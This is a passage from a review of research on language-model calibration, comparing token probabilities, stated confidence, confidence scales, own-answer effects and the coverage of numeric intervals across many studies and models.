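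A likely explanation is that models often answer a bare question with a full sentence, so a one-word answer gets a low probability even if the model is certain of the fact. An instruction to be brief removes this problem. The science and exam questions fit this explanation. When the researchers listed the options and told the models to reply with a letter, the bare prompt already fixed the form of the answer. The ECE gap then moved by less than 0.06 for four of the five models, and the better signal by AUROC never changed. For Qwen 3.5, the gap moved by 0.15 and 0.34.

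The confidence prompt had another advantage, because the models had written the scored answers in response to it. A model that always picks its most likely next token will give a high probability to what it just picked. To measure this effect, Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers with the prompt that asked only for a short guess. After the bare question, the two sets got nearly the same token scores, with an average difference of 0.008. After the confidence prompt, the answers written in response to that prompt scored 0.187 higher than the second set.

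This selection effect raises the scores but does not alone explain the better ranking. The second set of answers also had a much higher AUROC after the confidence prompt (0.730) than after the bare question (0.573), and the highest after the prompt that had produced them (0.775).

Other choices mattered less, or only in some contexts. Stricter grading, which required an exact match with a listed answer, changed the ECE gap by 0.181 after the bare question and by 0.005 after the confidence prompt. Using a different formula for calibration error changed the gap by at most 0.027 on average.

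Scoring the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own is a mistake that makes token probabilities look better than they are. It raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.783 after the confidence prompt. The reference answer contains information that the model did not have. It gets a high probability when the model's answer matches it and usually a low one when the model is wrong.

### Larger models, base models and limits

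The effect was at least as large in bigger models. Kim and Kang tested three versions of Qwen 2.5, with up to 72 billion parameters, and a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model. Changing the context moved the ECE gap by 0.31 to 0.36 and the AUROC gap by 0.20 to 0.30, and the ranking improved after the confidence prompt in every case. Asking for a whole number from 0 to 100 instead of a decimal did not change the main result either.

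The effect was weaker in base models, the text predictors that developers train further to make assistants. The gap moved by 0.14 on both measures, and the ranking improved in only 9 of 20 combinations. Post-training may therefore make token probabilities more sensitive to instructions. But the comparison is rough, because base models' replies were often not in the requested format, and the researchers could use only 12% of one model's replies and 16% of another's.

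All these models gave short answers to factual questions in English, without reasoning first, so the results may not extend to essays, long conversations or models that reason at length. The experiment would be difficult to repeat on many commercial models because it requires token probabilities for an answer that the researcher inserts.

The comparison also cannot show which signal is closer to what the model believes. Because token probabilities depend on wording, a gap between 15% and 80% may only mean that the model would have phrased the answer differently. Still, the results may explain the earlier disagreement. Ni and colleagues measured token probabilities with a prompt that asked about certainty, the kind of prompt under which token probabilities ranked answers best in the later experiment. Tian and colleagues used a prompt that did not ask about certainty, but they counted sampled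 answers, so they had no token scores to compare directly.

### Stated confidence in different answers

Stated probabilities are also hard to interpret. In a further test, Kim and Kang wrote an answer of their choice after "Guess:" and had the model add only the probability. They did not tell the model who had written the answer, and that information can affect its confidence.

The models gave an average probability of 18% to obviously wrong answers, which belonged to a different question, compared with 91% for their own right answers and 81% for their own wrong ones. The gap was much smaller when the wrong answer was plausible. A correct answer got only 5.6 percentage points more, on average, than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. In 46% of these pairs both answers got the same probability, and in 22% the wrong answer got more.

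The form of an answer made a bigger difference than whether it was correct. The trivia dataset lists several acceptable forms of each answer, and the main form got 11.4 points more than the first alternative. When the researchers compared that alternative with wrong answers, the wrong answers got 1.9 points more. The models usually wrote the main form themselves, so familiarity may explain why it got more points. On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 4.4 points more than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct one.

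Other ways of measuring confidence have a similar weakness. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods, including token probabilities, stated probabilities and P(True), on eleven models. They checked whether confidence stayed the same when they reworded the prompt or the answer, and whether it changed when the answer meant something different. Most methods passed the rewording checks but were poor at distinguishing answers with different meanings.

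A model can easily achieve stability by giving every answer 95% confidence. Xia and colleagues also simulated a method that based its confidence in each answer only on how hard the question was. This method had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. A model could therefore do well on the usual tests by recognising hard questions, without being able to judge its own answers.

Xia and colleagues found that most methods are robust to rewording, but they compared prompts with the same meaning. The largest change in Kim and Kang's experiment came from adding an instruction, so the two results are compatible.

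### Scales, rounding and wording

When a model states a probability, it uses very few of the available numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for their confidence from 0 to 100 on exam questions, arithmetic and TruthfulQA. Each model's three most common confidence values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2's most common value was 95, which it gave on 42% of the questions, and it was right on 85% of those.

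Dai and Wang then changed the scale. To measure how well confidence separated right from wrong answers, they called a reply "high confidence" if it lay above a fixed point on the scale, such as 90% of the way up. Let $H$ be the share of right answers with high confidence and $F$ the share of wrong answers with high confidence. Their measure is

$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Zero means that confidence carries no information about which answers are right.

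All the models did better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100, and they did worst on one from 0 to 5. GPT-5.2's values were 1.92 on the 0 to 20 scale, 1.84 on the 0 to 100 scale and 1.68 on the 0 to 5 scale. These differences are modest. If 30% of wrong answers got high confidence, these values would mean that 92%, 91% and 88% of right answers did. Some of the effect may come from the fixed cut-off, since only a 5 is above it on the 0 to 5 scale, while both 19 and 20 are above it on the 0 to 20 scale.

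When the ends of the scale were changed, models mostly kept giving numbers near the top, even when the scale started at 60. The prompt said that the lowest number meant no confidence and the highest meant complete certainty, so a model that keeps writing 90 on a scale from 60 to 100 has in effect lowered its confidence to 75%. Round numbers also remained common on unusual scales such as 0 to 73. The models seem to have reused familiar numbers without fully adjusting them to the new scale.

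Calibration also depends on how the stated probability is requested. *Just Ask for Calibration* compared requesting the probability in the same message as the answer with requesting it in a second message. For GPT-3.5, using a second message raised expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.068 to 0.131 on trivia and from 0.234 to 0.340 on science questions. The researchers also let models choose phrases such as "almost certain" and converted these into numbers using a survey of 123 people. For GPT-4, phrases gave worse calibration than numbers on trivia (an ECE of 0.051 against 0.024) but better calibration on science questions (0.148 against 0.201).

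The best prompt depends on the model. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) reports that very small models did better with simple prompts and large models with more complex ones. When Xiong and colleagues compared five prompts, asking for several guesses worked best for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4, the most consistent improvement came from showing it an answer in a new conversation and asking how likely that answer was to be correct.

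### Asking for more than one possibility

Asking for several guesses often reduces overconfidence. When Tian and colleagues asked GPT-4 for four guesses with a probability for each, and used the most probable one, its ECE fell from 0.201 to 0.056 on science questions and from 0.350 to 0.198 on TruthfulQA. On trivia, where it was already well calibrated, ECE rose from 0.024 to 0.041. The extra guesses improved the model's ranking of its answers at most slightly on any of the three datasets.

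The models were probably overconfident on the two harder datasets, so the improvement suggests that considering alternatives lowered their stated probabilities. People in Campbell's studies instead gave higher probabilities when they divided 100% between two options than when they chose one and rated it. But the tasks differed, because the models had to think of the alternatives themselves and their probabilities didn't have to add up to 100%.

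In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) tested a related method on questions without a known answer. Models gave the probability of a statement about a described scene, then gave it again after learning one new fact. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. In one format, the model gave a single probability. In the other, it gave five possible probabilities with a weight for each, and a program calculated the weighted average.

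The study covered 15 setups, including recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In every one, the five-estimate format reduced the share of answers at the extreme ends of the scale, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. But in most setups it also reduced how far the new fact moved the probability, by as much as 13.7 points. Nobody knows the correct probabilities for these scenes, so the experiment cannot show which format was better calibrated.

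Averaging alone can produce part of this pattern, because the mean of five different estimates is always less extreme than the most extreme of them. The same reply can therefore look cautious or responsive depending on how the researcher summarises it. In 14 of the 15 setups, the probability moved more when Jhang used only the most heavily weighted estimate instead of the average. For one version of Google's Gemma model, the average moved 2.9 points less than the single probability, but the most heavily weighted estimate moved 0.6 points more.

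### A percentage or a category

Changing the format can even affect whether a model gives any confidence. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, write code to predict which children would be the subject of another call to a child-protection hotline.

Some children had received help after the first call, which made another call less likely. A program trained on all the records could therefore underestimate the risk similar children would face without help. One solution is to train it only on children whose cases the agency had not investigated.

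After each model had written its code, the researchers asked how confident it was that its choice of records avoided this problem. They asked in two ways, each time continuing from the same conversation. They requested a percentage in one version and offered four categories, from "very confident" to "not at all confident", in the other. In both, the model could answer "N/A" if its code made no attempt to avoid the problem.

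In 331 of 1,260 cases, the model answered "N/A" when asked for a percentage but chose a category when asked for a confidence category. The reverse happened only 4 times. The model gave its confidence both times in 832 cases and answered "N/A" both times in 57. In the remaining 36, it answered "N/A" to the percentage question and gave both a category and "N/A" to the category question.

The "N/A" replies to the percentage question were often appropriate. Models gave them for 75% of the programs that failed to deal with the problem and for 13% of those that succeeded. A researcher who used only the category question would have recorded a level of confidence in many of these cases instead.

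Zhang and Coston caution that the choice between numbers and categories may not be the cause, because the wording and the available answers also differed. In the percentage version, a separate sentence explained "N/A", while the category version listed it last, right after "not at all confident". A model whose code ignored the problem could reasonably have picked either, and the 36 mixed replies contained both. Repeating the experiment with the same explanation of "N/A" in both versions would help separate the effect of the scale from the effect of the wording.

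## Experiments that ask how likely a given answer or range is to be right

In some experiments, researchers fix the claim and ask the model only for the probability that it is right. The claim may be the model's own earlier answer, an option from a list or a range of numbers. Even then, how calibrated the model appears depends on the scale it answers on, which claims the test includes and who appears to have made them.

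### Two scales for one judgement

On a half-range scale, the model picks one of two answers and gives its confidence in that answer, from 50% to 100%. On a full-range scale, the researcher supplies a statement and the model gives the probability that it is true, from 0% to 100%. If the model's replies are consistent, both scales give the same information, since a 20% probability that a statement is true means 80% confidence that it is false.

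A researcher who looks only at averages can still reach opposite conclusions from the two scales. Suppose half the statements in a test are true, and a model gives every true statement a 95% probability of being true and every false one 45%. Its average probability on the full scale is 70%, but only 50% of the statements are true, so it looks overconfident by 20 points. On the half-range scale, it picks the right side every time, with 95% confidence in half its picks and 55% in the rest. Its average confidence is 75% and its accuracy is 100%, so it looks underconfident by 25 points. The results differ because the full-scale average reflects the model's tendency to accept statements as true, while the half-range average reflects how sure it is of its picks.

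Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested whether models give consistent probabilities when the question is reversed. They took the answers that Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash had given to 99 trivia questions and asked for the probability that each answer was right. They then asked for the probability that it was wrong and subtracted that from 100%. The two results differed by an average of 6.6 percentage points for Sonnet and 4.3 for DeepSeek. Rewording the original question changed the results by 5.3 and 8.4 points respectively, so reversing the question did not consistently have a larger effect than rewording it.

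Asking for confidence in a second call instead of together with the answer made a bigger difference. DeepSeek's ECE rose from 0.029 to 0.133 in the second call, where its confidence averaged 78% on answers that were right 91% of the time. Sonnet's rose from 0.048 to 0.075. (The researchers call the second reading P(True), but the models wrote it out as a number.) Each model made only eight or nine errors, so these figures are rough. Grading mistakes also matter on such a small test, because a confident correct answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence. Automatic grading had marked seven correct answers as wrong.

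### Judging every option separately

In a multiple-choice test, researchers usually score confidence only in the option the model chose. They can instead present each option separately and ask how likely it is to be right. Kadavath and colleagues did this in 2022 with the correct answer to each question and one randomly chosen wrong answer. P(True), the probability the model assigned to an answer being right, was well calibrated for their largest model, except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

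In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six open models about all four options of exam questions from the MMLU dataset. They tested each model, drawn from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, as a base model and after post-training. They ran the post-trained versions both with and without the chat format, the markers that separate a user's messages from the assistant's.

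The researchers measured confidence in three ways: P(True), a percentage, and one of seven verbal labels from "very low" to "very high", which they converted into evenly spaced numbers. For the percentages and labels, they compared the model's probabilities for all the permitted replies, corrected for its general preference for some of them, and chose the reply with the highest corrected probability, rather than letting the model write freely. For comparison, they also read the probabilities of the answer letters. The table gives the average ECE over the six models.

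| Version and prompt | Answer letter | P(True) | Percentage | Verbal label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.062 | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Post-trained, no chat format | 0.193 | 0.272 | 0.548 | 0.453 |
| Post-trained, chat format, answer in the assistant's message | 0.220 | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Post-trained, chat format, answer in the user's message | – | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

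Most of the loss of calibration came from post-training, which raised the ECE of the answer letters by an average of 0.131. Adding the chat format raised it by another 0.027. The effects varied widely between models. For P(True), post-training and the chat format together raised the smaller Gemma model's ECE from 0.021 to 0.655, but the larger Llama model's only from 0.027 to 0.113. In three of the six models, the chat format by itself improved the calibration of P(True).

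An ECE of 0.6 is much higher than those in earlier sections, but it isn't directly comparable because it covers all four options, not just the one the model would choose. Three of the four are always wrong, so a calibrated model's probabilities would average 25%. Suppose a model gives 90% to the option it would choose, which is right 80% of the time, and 60% to each of the others. Its ECE is 0.10 if only the chosen option is scored, but 0.43 if all four are, mostly because the model gives 60% to options that are right about 7% of the time.

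The models in this study made that kind of error. When the answer was in the assistant's message, their probabilities for the four options added up to an average of 198% to 315%, depending on the method. Michael and colleagues could not have found this, because they asked for all the probabilities in one reply and rescaled them to add up to 100%.

In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025), models gave separate confidence ratings to their main answer and to each of ten alternatives they had made up. Total confidence was higher on questions the models got wrong, which fits the idea that uncertain models are more easily swayed by any suggestion. A high probability for one answer is therefore weaker evidence that it is right if the model would also give the alternatives high probabilities.

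### Whose answer it appears to be

The last two rows of the table come from the main experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, which changed only who seemed to have given the answer. The answer appeared either in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. On average, the models gave higher confidence to answers presented as their own, by 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for verbal labels.

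This happened with every model and method, but the size of the rise varied widely. For percentages, it was 1.5 points in the larger Llama model and 35 in the larger Qwen model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also showed rises of 8, 11 and 22 points. The effect appeared on arithmetic problems, TruthfulQA and exam questions without listed options as well.

In the main test, the researchers inserted each of the four options in turn as the model's "own" answer, so these answers were not really the models' choices. A model that usually writes what it considers correct could reasonably treat its own earlier answer as evidence, which would mislead it here. The wording may also contribute, since the prompt said "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other when asking for a percentage or label.

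Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence. Doing so lowered average ECE by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the method. But when confidence is far too high, almost anything that lowers it improves calibration. They measured ECE, the Brier score and average confidence, none of which isolates discrimination, so it remains unclear whether the change also makes confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

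Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found the same effect with answers the models had chosen. They asked models, mainly Google's open model Gemma 3 12B, which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then asked again, either showing the model its first answer or replacing it with "xx". In both cases they read confidence from the token probabilities of the two options.

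When Gemma was asked a question a second time and could see its first answer, it never changed that answer, and its confidence in it rose by about 21 points. The researchers treated this increase as overconfidence because confidence should not change without new information. When the first answer was hidden, the average change was 0.1 points. The increase disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model.

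Simple copying doesn't explain this. In a separate test, the researchers asked the model which of two numbers was even and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model then switched away from the wrong answer 75% of the time, so it was still taking the question into account.

These effects are larger than the preference Kim and Kang found for a model's own wrong answers, but they compared different answers and did not say who wrote them.

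The own-answer effect complicates one of the tests by Michael and colleagues, in which models rated 1,790 supplied answers, 52% of them correct. The prompt told the models that the answers were their own. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted nearly all of them, with an average confidence of 96%, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 54%. Because no version of the test attributed the answers to someone else, it's unclear how much of Claude's overconfidence came from being told the answers were its own.

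### Hard and easy questions

The 9 points of overconfidence that Michael and colleagues found are an average over eleven models and six sets of questions. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. On logic puzzles from the law school admission test, the models averaged 84% confidence and 59% accuracy. On reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, they averaged 82% confidence and 94% accuracy.

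Average confidence was almost the same on both sets, although accuracy differed by 35 points. Part of this pattern is statistical, because confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy and only partly follows changes in difficulty.

A question's difficulty also depends on the model. GPT-4o solved 36% of the logic puzzles with an average confidence of 86%. The reasoning model o3, which works through a problem at length before answering, solved 97% of the same puzzles with an average confidence of 82%. Although the two models reported similar confidence, GPT-4o was overconfident by 50 percentage points and o3 was underconfident by 15.

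The format may have contributed to the underconfidence. Most models were underconfident on two sets, the SAT questions and a set of science questions, and both required a probability for every option. A model that gives a few percent to each wrong option can't give the right one 100%. But the logic puzzles used this format too, so it doesn't prevent overconfidence on hard questions.

More recent models are not always overconfident either. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 200 multiple-choice questions, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four question types. Larger models and those given more time to reason were generally better calibrated, but newer models were not always better than older ones.

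A two-choice question is easier than an open version of the same question, which makes it hard to compare a model's calibration on the two. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions and guesses on the rest. It will get 80% right in the two-choice format but only about 60% right in the open one. If it reports 90% confidence in both, it will be overconfident by 10 points on the two-choice questions and 30 on the open ones, even though its ability and reported confidence are the same.

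Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the same models MMLU questions with and without listed options. The own-answer effect was smaller without options, at 7.5 points for P(True), 16.5 for percentages and 19.6 for verbal labels. For the open questions, however, they published only the differences between the two apparent authors, so their results don't show which format gives better calibration. Kim and Kang also used both formats, but to compare token probabilities with stated ones. A direct test would report calibration for both formats and account for answers that are right by chance.

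### Judging a range around the model's own guess

LifeEval, a life-expectancy test by Michael and colleagues, varies the difficulty of its questions while keeping the same subject matter. Each question gives a person's sex, the age they have reached, and how many years the model's guess at their age at death can be off by.

US life tables provide the correct probability. Suppose the model guesses age $k$ and the radius is $r$. For each age $i$, let $S_i$ be the chance that the person lives to that age and $q_i$ the chance that someone who reaches it dies at that age. The probability that the guess is close enough is

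$$P = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i.$$

Scoring confidence against this probability removes the luck of whether a particular person dies at 78 or 85. It also accounts for poor guesses, because the formula gives the chance of success for whatever age the model chose.

With a one-year radius, the models stated an average probability of 34.2%, while the true figure was 9.6%. With a 20-year radius, they stated 80.5%, while the true figure was 92.0%. The models would therefore appear badly overconfident in a test that used only the narrowest range and underconfident in one that used only the widest. The average result depends on the mix of ranges in the test.

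In the river example, the belief was too narrow, so confidence was too high for any range around the guess. A belief that is only too narrow can't produce the underconfidence seen here at 20 years. A belief with a sharp peak and long tails could fit both results, and so could a habit of avoiding very low and very high percentages.

The five reasoning models were much better calibrated than the six ordinary chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. The two groups guessed about equally well. The chat models' guesses had a 52.8% chance of being close enough, compared with 54.2% for the reasoning models and 56.8% for the best possible guesses. The difference came from their confidence, which averaged 66.5% for the chat models and 53.5% for the reasoning models.

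The chat models also adjusted less to the radius and the person's age. The slope of overconfidence against question difficulty is 1 if confidence doesn't respond to difficulty and 0 if it responds fully. It was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3 and 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1.

Some models may have done well by recalling the life tables. A language model that checked the written reasoning found strong signs of this in about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an ECE of 0.037 on the 692 questions where its reasoning showed no such signs, so good calibration on this task doesn't seem to require recalling the tables.

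LifeEval avoids the weakness in the experiment by Hansson and colleagues, whose judges rated ranges centred on other people's guesses. But it doesn't test the other half of the comparison, interval production, in which the models would have to choose a range for a requested probability.

### Confidence before there is an answer

If seeing an answer as its own raises a model's confidence, asking for its confidence before it answers might improve calibration. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* tested this with Answer-Free Confidence Estimation. The model reads ten questions and estimates how many it could answer correctly, without answering any. It answers them in a separate prompt.

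The questions covered physics, chemistry and biology at high school, college and expert level. The fairest comparison is with a prompt that had the model answer ten questions and then estimate how many it got right, since both methods ask for one figure per group. The table gives the average ECE over the nine combinations of subject and level. (The study's own column of averages swaps the values for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, so these come from its results for each subject.)

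| Model | Confidence stated with each answer | Estimate after answering ten questions | Estimate without answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.132 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.332 | 0.387 | 0.138 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.270 | 0.247 | 0.145 |

The method helped most on expert questions, where the models had been very overconfident. On easy questions it often made the models underconfident. In college biology, where Llama got 90% right, its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.014 with the ordinary prompt to 0.171 with the method.

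GPT-4o also answered 100 short factual questions from SimpleQA, a difficult test. With the ordinary prompt, its average confidence was 87%, its accuracy 31% and its ECE 0.56. With the answer-free method, its average confidence was 25%, its accuracy 36% and its reported ECE 0.06. The 0.06 must be an error or come from a different calculation, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is 11 points here. That gap is still much smaller than the 56 points with the ordinary prompt.

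However well calibrated it is, an estimate for ten questions can't show which of them the model will get wrong.

Confidence before and after an answer also refers to different events. *CALIBER* (2026) sets out the distinction for a question $x$, written reasoning $z$ and an answer $\hat{y}$. Before answering, the model estimates

$$P(\text{correct} \mid x),$$

the chance that it will solve the question. Afterwards it estimates

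$$P(\text{correct} \mid x, z, \hat{y}),$$

the chance that this particular answer is right. A model that solves a question in six attempts out of ten should say 60% beforehand. If it then notices a mistake in its working, it should say much less. Both figures can be well calibrated even though they differ.

Kadavath and colleagues trained models to give the first kind of estimate, which they call P(IK), for "I know". They had each model answer every question 30 times, then trained an added output to predict the share of correct answers from the question alone. The largest model's estimates were well calibrated on new trivia questions. Models trained only on trivia were often poorly calibrated on other kinds of tasks, where they were mostly underconfident.

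In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) tested whether models give better confidence estimates once they have an answer and its working. The study asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models for their confidence before and after they answered each question. Confidence given after answering was usually better, though the gains were mostly modest. On mathematics problems, the two commercial models' average ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.21 and their AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.77. On logic problems, their confidence before answering better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

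These results seem to conflict with those for Answer-Free Confidence Estimation, but the studies used different models and tasks, and Kale asked about one question at a time. The answer-free method made its largest gains on hard questions, where lower confidence was bound to improve calibration. By contrast, a model that works through a mathematics problem can find out whether its solution is consistent, which it can't tell from the question alone.

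## Experiments that ask models for numeric intervals

People look most overconfident when asked to produce numeric intervals. Michael and colleagues did not include this format in their life-expectancy test, but several groups have now tried it on language models.

### How often the truth falls inside

Epstein and colleagues took 1,000 estimation questions from Science Olympiad, a school competition, and used half for testing. They asked three small commercial models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, for intervals at confidence levels from 90% to 99.8%. The 99% intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time on average. Three open models were overconfident too.

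Newer models did even worse on questions about population statistics. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 400 questions, such as what percentage of Americans had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. The models' 95% intervals contained the true figure between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and how long it reasoned.

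The wording of the questions may explain part of this shortfall. One of the example questions asks for a percentage with "a 95% confidence interval", a phrase that in statistics usually describes the sampling error of a survey. Large surveys have small sampling errors, so a model that interpreted the phrase this way could give a narrow interval even if its estimate was uncertain. But the models' estimates were also often far off. On percentage questions from a US health survey, their median estimate was 18%, while the median true value was 40%.

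Qin and Andriushchenko let eleven models search about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025, then asked them to forecast figures that became known between September 2025 and January 2026. No model's 90% intervals reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest coverage, 61.5%.

Models' intervals also miss the true value too often when the models can calculate them from data. *CausalDS* (2026) tests AI agents on data analysis, including estimates of how much a treatment changes an outcome. Every model's 95% intervals covered the true effect less than 95% of the time, and most models' intervals covered it much less often. Individual scores are imprecise because one exam had only seven such tasks per run and the other had 34.

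The main exception is Vivalt (2026), *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* Vivalt gave six models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies and asked the models to forecast the results. The papers came out after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers, though the newest models could be tested on fewer. For each result, the models gave a 10th and a 90th percentile, which form an 80% interval. For five of the models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, these intervals contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the results, which is not significantly different from 80%. GPT-5.1's intervals contained 65.3%.

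Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the five models near the target, but its 90% intervals covered only 73.6% of the answers in the news-forecasting test, so better models can't be the whole explanation.

The task may have made calibration easier. A registered plan usually gives the planned sample size, which helps a model judge how much the result could vary by chance. Vivalt also told the models to allow for sampling error and uncertainty about the true effect, and asked for percentiles instead of a range, which gave people better intervals in experiments by Soll and Klayman. Nobody has varied these features one at a time. GPT-6 Astra could also still be moderately overconfident, because its questions came from only 21 papers, and its answers about the same paper tend to be right or wrong together.

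Asking for a whole probability distribution also gives mixed results. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 178 statistics they were unlikely to have seen, such as the average funding of non-technology companies outside the US with more than ten employees. The models chose a type of curve and set its centre and spread. Their distributions were too narrow for company finance and health but too wide for the labour market. In company finance, even the best models' intervals had to extend three standard deviations on either side of the centre to contain 80% of the true values, whereas 1.3 would be enough for a calibrated normal distribution.

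Hobor and colleagues took some of their questions from the same health survey and job-listing site as Renda and colleagues, but found severe overconfidence overall. The prompt may explain the difference, but so may the models and the exact questions, which also differed. Renda and colleagues told the models to express their uncertainty about the population figure and to explain how certain they were, which makes it harder to mistake the request for one about sampling error.

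The table sets out the interval results. It gives the requested probability and the lowest and highest coverage of any model.

| Study | Questions | Requested | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epstein and colleagues | Estimates to the nearest power of ten | 99% | About 65% on average |
| Hobor and colleagues | Population statistics | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Forecasts with news search | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% |
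| Vivalt | Results of economics studies | 80% | 65.3% to 82.9% |

### Whether the requested probability matters

If a model follows the requested confidence level, its intervals should be wider at 95% than at 60%. Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, tested this with two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. They collected almost 7,000 questions with numerical answers, covering company accounts, medicine and the general exam subjects in MMLU, and asked each one five times at each of five confidence levels.

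The next table gives GPT-4o-mini's coverage with the basic prompt. The last column adds the same model's results on the Science Olympiad questions.

| Requested | Company accounts | Medicine | MMLU | Science Olympiad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 17% | 60% | 69% | – |
| 70% | 16% | 60% | 68% | – |
| 80% | 18% | 61% | 68% | – |
| 90% | 19% | 60% | 68% | 63% |
| 95% | 21% | 60% | 67% | 59% |
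| 99% | – | – | – | 64% |

Coverage hardly changed with the requested confidence level, so the researcher's choice of level can determine whether the model appears underconfident or overconfident. On MMLU, the model was underconfident by 9 points when asked for 60% intervals and overconfident by 28 points when asked for 95% intervals, although the two sets of intervals contained the answer about equally often.

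Bahaj and colleagues also report almost no correlation between the requested level and the width of the interval. This is weaker evidence than the flat coverage, because the true answers ranged from below zero to almost ten trillion. A few questions with huge answers dominate such a correlation, so it could be close to zero even if the model had doubled the width of every interval when the requested level rose from 60% to 95%.

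Coverage on company accounts may be low because the models never saw the relevant financial reports. The questions come from a dataset about such reports, but the published parts of the prompt include only the question and instructions. Without the reports, the models would have had little chance of knowing the figures, though a well-calibrated model would still have given very wide intervals.

More recent models do give wider intervals when asked for a higher confidence level, but not wide enough. In the forecasting test, Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals. All three widened their intervals as the level rose, but their coverage was below the requested level each time, and the shortfall grew at higher levels. Leaving the level out of the prompt lowered coverage. GPT-5.4's intervals covered 75.3% of answers when the prompt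 asked for 90% intervals and 68.2% when it named no level. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 73.6% and 67.0%.

Models seem better at adjusting their intervals to the difficulty of the question. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini gave the widest intervals, relative to the size of the numbers, on company accounts, which were the hardest questions, and the narrowest on MMLU, which was the easiest. In Vivalt's study, forecasts with wider intervals tended to have larger errors. Qin and Andriushchenko found the same pattern, but they divided both the width and the error by the true answer. This can create a correlation by itself, because a small true answer makes both results large. In Renda and colleagues' study, uncertainty predicted accuracy well for health statistics but not consistently for the other two subjects.

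Asking the same question again can also change the interval. Bahaj and colleagues combined nine of GPT-4o-mini's intervals for each question, at mixed confidence levels, into one that ran from the lowest bound to the highest. This raised coverage on company accounts from 18% to 55%, and on MMLU from 68% to 85%. Any widening raises coverage, but gains this large mean that a single interval often left out values the model would include on another attempt. This fits Epstein and colleagues' suggestion that a model uses only part of its belief each time it answers.

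### Large numbers, longer reasoning and web search

In the news-forecasting test, models' intervals contained the correct answer less often when that answer was large. For most models, the intervals contained more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of answers above 100,000. For several models, they contained less than half of the answers above 100,000. Large and small answers come from different kinds of questions, so size may not be the only cause.

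Mistakes about units may contribute. Renda and colleagues dropped one small Llama model from most of their analysis because it kept misreading the units. Such mistakes also have a large effect on the interval score. If a model confuses thousands with millions and misses by a factor of 1,000, the penalty is about 138, using natural logarithms and a 90% interval. One such mistake in every 100 questions would add 1.4 to a model's average score. For comparison, GPT-5.4's average score was 7.3.

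More reasoning helps in only some studies. When given background information, Claude Opus 4.5's coverage on the forecasting questions rose from 65% at low reasoning effort to 73% at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 70% to 73% and Gemini 3 Pro from 63% to 65%, while GPT-5.1 stayed between 76% and 78%. Hobor and colleagues found no significant effect of effort on coverage, although the intervals got wider relative to the estimates. Renda and colleagues also found little difference. Reasoning may help more when the prompt contains information to reason about than when the model has to rely on memory.

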